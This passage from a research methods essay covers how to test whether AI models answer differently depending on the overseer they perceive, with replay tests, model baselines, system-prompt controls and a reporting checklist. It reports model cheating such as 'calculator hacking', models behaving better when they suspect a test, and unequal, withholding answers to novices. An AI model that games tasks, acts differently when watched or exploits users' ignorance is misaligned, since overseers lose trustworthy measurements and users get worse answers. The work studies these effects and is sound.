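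Their predictions correlated closely with the rates they measured after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some were far off. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit a type of cheating they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real set-ups, including the tools available to the model, rather than from changes in what users wrote.

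A replay test can avoid much of this problem by generating new replies to both copies under the same conditions. Researchers should not compare a new reply to the altered copy with the reply the participant originally received. The company may have updated the model since then, or the system prompt may have been different, and either change could look like an effect of the participant's identity.

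Researchers without their own recordings could use public ones. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had five of its models write new final replies. These conversations show how real people write, but researchers would have to pick out questions with known answers and estimate how much each writer knew.

The main limitation is that a recorded participant can't react to a new reply. If the model gives a worse answer, a replay doesn't show whether the participant would have spotted the mistake or asked for more detail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss how users and models adapt to each other, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions in early trials. This adaptation may matter more here because the earlier replies in a recorded conversation were written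 for the original participant. A simple explanation near the start could lead the model to keep explaining things simply, even after the researchers have made the participant sound expert.

Researchers can partly deal with this by also testing opening messages, which have no earlier replies. Rewording a message carries the same risk as a relay, because it may clarify the question. Adding a job title leaves the question unchanged but is a less natural cue. If both changes affect the answers similarly, the effect is more likely to come from how the model perceives the overseer.

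The recordings can also provide a better model-alone baseline. Researchers send the participant's messages to the model again, add a fixed final request to choose one of the options, and score the choice. No participant judges the replies, so the score measures how well the model does with the questions people ask. The baseline prompt in the first study by Recchia and colleagues asked for a single letter, whereas participants could ask the model to explain its reasoning.

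The 2022 assistant scored 57.2% on the plain exam prompt, and participants scored 75.4% with its help. Suppose it had scored 66% (an invented figure) on participants' own messages. About 9 points of the gain would then come from better answers in conversation and about 9 from participants' own knowledge and judgment. This baseline separates the model's contribution from the participants', but it doesn't isolate the perceived-overseer effect, because participants' messages differ from exam questions in many ways. Researchers should settle the scoring rules in advance, because asking the model for a final answer can itself change that answer, and a participant who resets the chat leaves several conversations to choose from.

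### Checking whom the model thinks it is addressing

If a replay test finds no difference, the model may treat novices and experts alike, or it may not have detected the change in cues. To find out which, researchers can ask the model, in a copy of each finished conversation, how much the user seems to know about the subject. If it rates the apparent novices and experts the same, the cues were probably too weak for the test to reveal much.

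A model may react to signs that it doesn't report, so researchers with open-weight models can also probe its activations. Having another model read the conversation is easier but only shows whether the signs are there, not whether the supervised model responded to them.

The check should also vary whether the model expects anyone to verify its answer, since a novice may have an expert colleague who can. Researchers could tell the model in half of the conversations that a specialist will review its answer, while keeping the user's apparent expertise the same. A model that is simplifying for a novice should answer much the same either way, whereas one that is exploiting the novice's ignorance should become more accurate when it expects a review. An improvement would not be conclusive, because mentioning a specialist might also make an honest model more thorough.

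Researchers can use the model's ratings of participants to check that the experiment worked, but they should not adjust the results for these ratings, because the model's perception of the overseer is usually a mediator.

### Using models in place of non-experts

In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model replaces the human non-expert, which makes thousands of answers per group affordable. Researchers can also control what the overseer lacks, for example by giving it only part of a story that the supervised model reads in full. They can then repeat the experiment with the same overseer and change only the wording of its messages.

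But a weak model may write differently from a person who knows little. Its messages may be fluent and well organized even when it fails to follow the argument, and the supervised model may respond as it would to a competent user. A stronger model told to play a novice may produce a caricature instead. Either way, the experiment measures how the supervised model treats a simulated user, and it may treat real novices differently.

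Artificial sandwiching also leaves nothing to oversee if the two models differ only in ability, because the weak one does best by accepting everything the strong one tells it. Researchers often create a conflict by assigning the strong model a wrong answer to defend, but then the strong model can't choose a different answer for a novice than for an expert. To study the perceived-overseer effect, researchers should let the strong model choose its own answer and use questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

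Simulated overseers are most useful for testing many cues cheaply. If a cue makes a clear difference, researchers can test it again on messages that real people wrote.

### Instructing the model to treat everyone alike

A system prompt is the easiest control to add. Akpinar and colleagues tested one that told models to act as objective question-answering assistants and give accurate, clear and concise answers. For users whose backgrounds were irrelevant to the question, the prompt reduced the relative change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA from 22% to 0.3%, but reduced Claude 3 Sonnet's only from 89% to 58%.

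The instruction was also less effective on other questions. With it, all six models in the study still did significantly worse on PubMedQA when the user's background was unrelated to the question, with losses ranging from about 3 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 22 points for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost more than half of its accuracy on SimpleQA for credulous users. Akpinar and colleagues used the instruction throughout their comparison of novices and experts, so we don't know how much it changed the differences between them.

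Yousefi and colleagues tried a more specific system prompt. It listed core facts about quitting smoking that every user should receive when relevant, including the names of prescription drugs, and let the model adapt its tone and vocabulary. It told the model not to shorten answers because a user seemed young or inexpert, and not to send users to a doctor instead of answering. The table shows the average number of facts per answer, out of seven, and the gap between the age groups that were told about prescription drugs most and least often. Only the age gaps include the question about pregnancy.

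| Model | Facts without prompt | Facts with prompt | Age gap without prompt | Age gap with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 | 4.66 | 32 points | 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 | 5.08 | 48 points | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 | 5.14 | 43 points | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 | 5.77 | 60 points | 10 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 | 6.05 | 67 points | 5 points |
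| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 | 5.53 | 45 points | 10 points |

The age gap narrowed in all six models, but the effect on completeness was uneven. Grok 4.3's answers contained fewer facts and were less than half as long as before. Part of the drop was intentional, because the prompt discouraged methods without good evidence, and Grok almost stopped mentioning quitting abruptly without aids. But the share of its answers that mentioned health risks also fell from 83% to 63%, although the prompt required mentioning them.

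Differences by expertise were harder to remove. Five of the six models had given experts fewer facts than novices, and the prompt narrowed this gap in only three of those five. It narrowed the difference in referrals to doctors and other authorities in all six models. This difference fell from 43 points to 3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 52 to 36 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

A list of required facts is of limited use in sandwiching, because non-experts don't know enough to write one and the rules don't allow them to use one from the experts. General instructions to be objective avoid this problem, but there is weaker evidence that they work. In either case, the experiment measures how the model behaves with the instruction, so the result applies to real use only if the developer keeps the instruction in place. Researchers who add an instruction should also run a condition without it.

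### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that current models often suspect that researchers are testing them, so artificial identity cues may themselves change a model's behavior. For example, a biography that stresses someone's lack of schooling just before a science question might reveal the purpose of the test. The model could then take extra care to treat the person fairly, and the test would miss an effect that real users experience.

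Telling a model the purpose of an evaluation may affect its behavior more than telling it that it is being evaluated. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

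A small experiment on one newer model suggests that a single sentence can be enough to change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Hsu and Arnesen.

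Another reason to prefer recorded messages to invented biographies is that they may be less likely to make a model suspect a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that models replying to real conversations showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Altering the messages could make these signs more common, so researchers should compare how often they appear with the altered and unaltered copies. If they appear more often with one version, the difference in accuracy may not come from the user's apparent expertise.

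### What to report

Most of the information needed to judge whether a perceived-overseer effect could explain a result is cheap to record. A report on an oversight experiment should include at least the following:

- **Purpose:** whether the experiment compares protocols or predicts how a model will treat its real overseers.
- **Information about the overseer:** everything the model received in each condition, including system prompts, descriptions of the judge, participants' messages and any memory of earlier chats.
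- **Baseline:** the exact prompt behind the model-alone score, and the model's accuracy on participants' own messages.
- **Answers in conversation:** what the model told each participant, recorded separately from the participant's final choice.
- **Replay result:** the change in the model's accuracy when only the identity cues change, with a confidence interval, or a plain statement that nobody tested this.
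- **Rewriting:** if software altered any messages, examples of the changes and the results of a check for added or corrected content.
- **Sample size:** the numbers of people, questions and answers, and the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect.
- **Suspicion of a test:** how often the model mentioned one in each condition.
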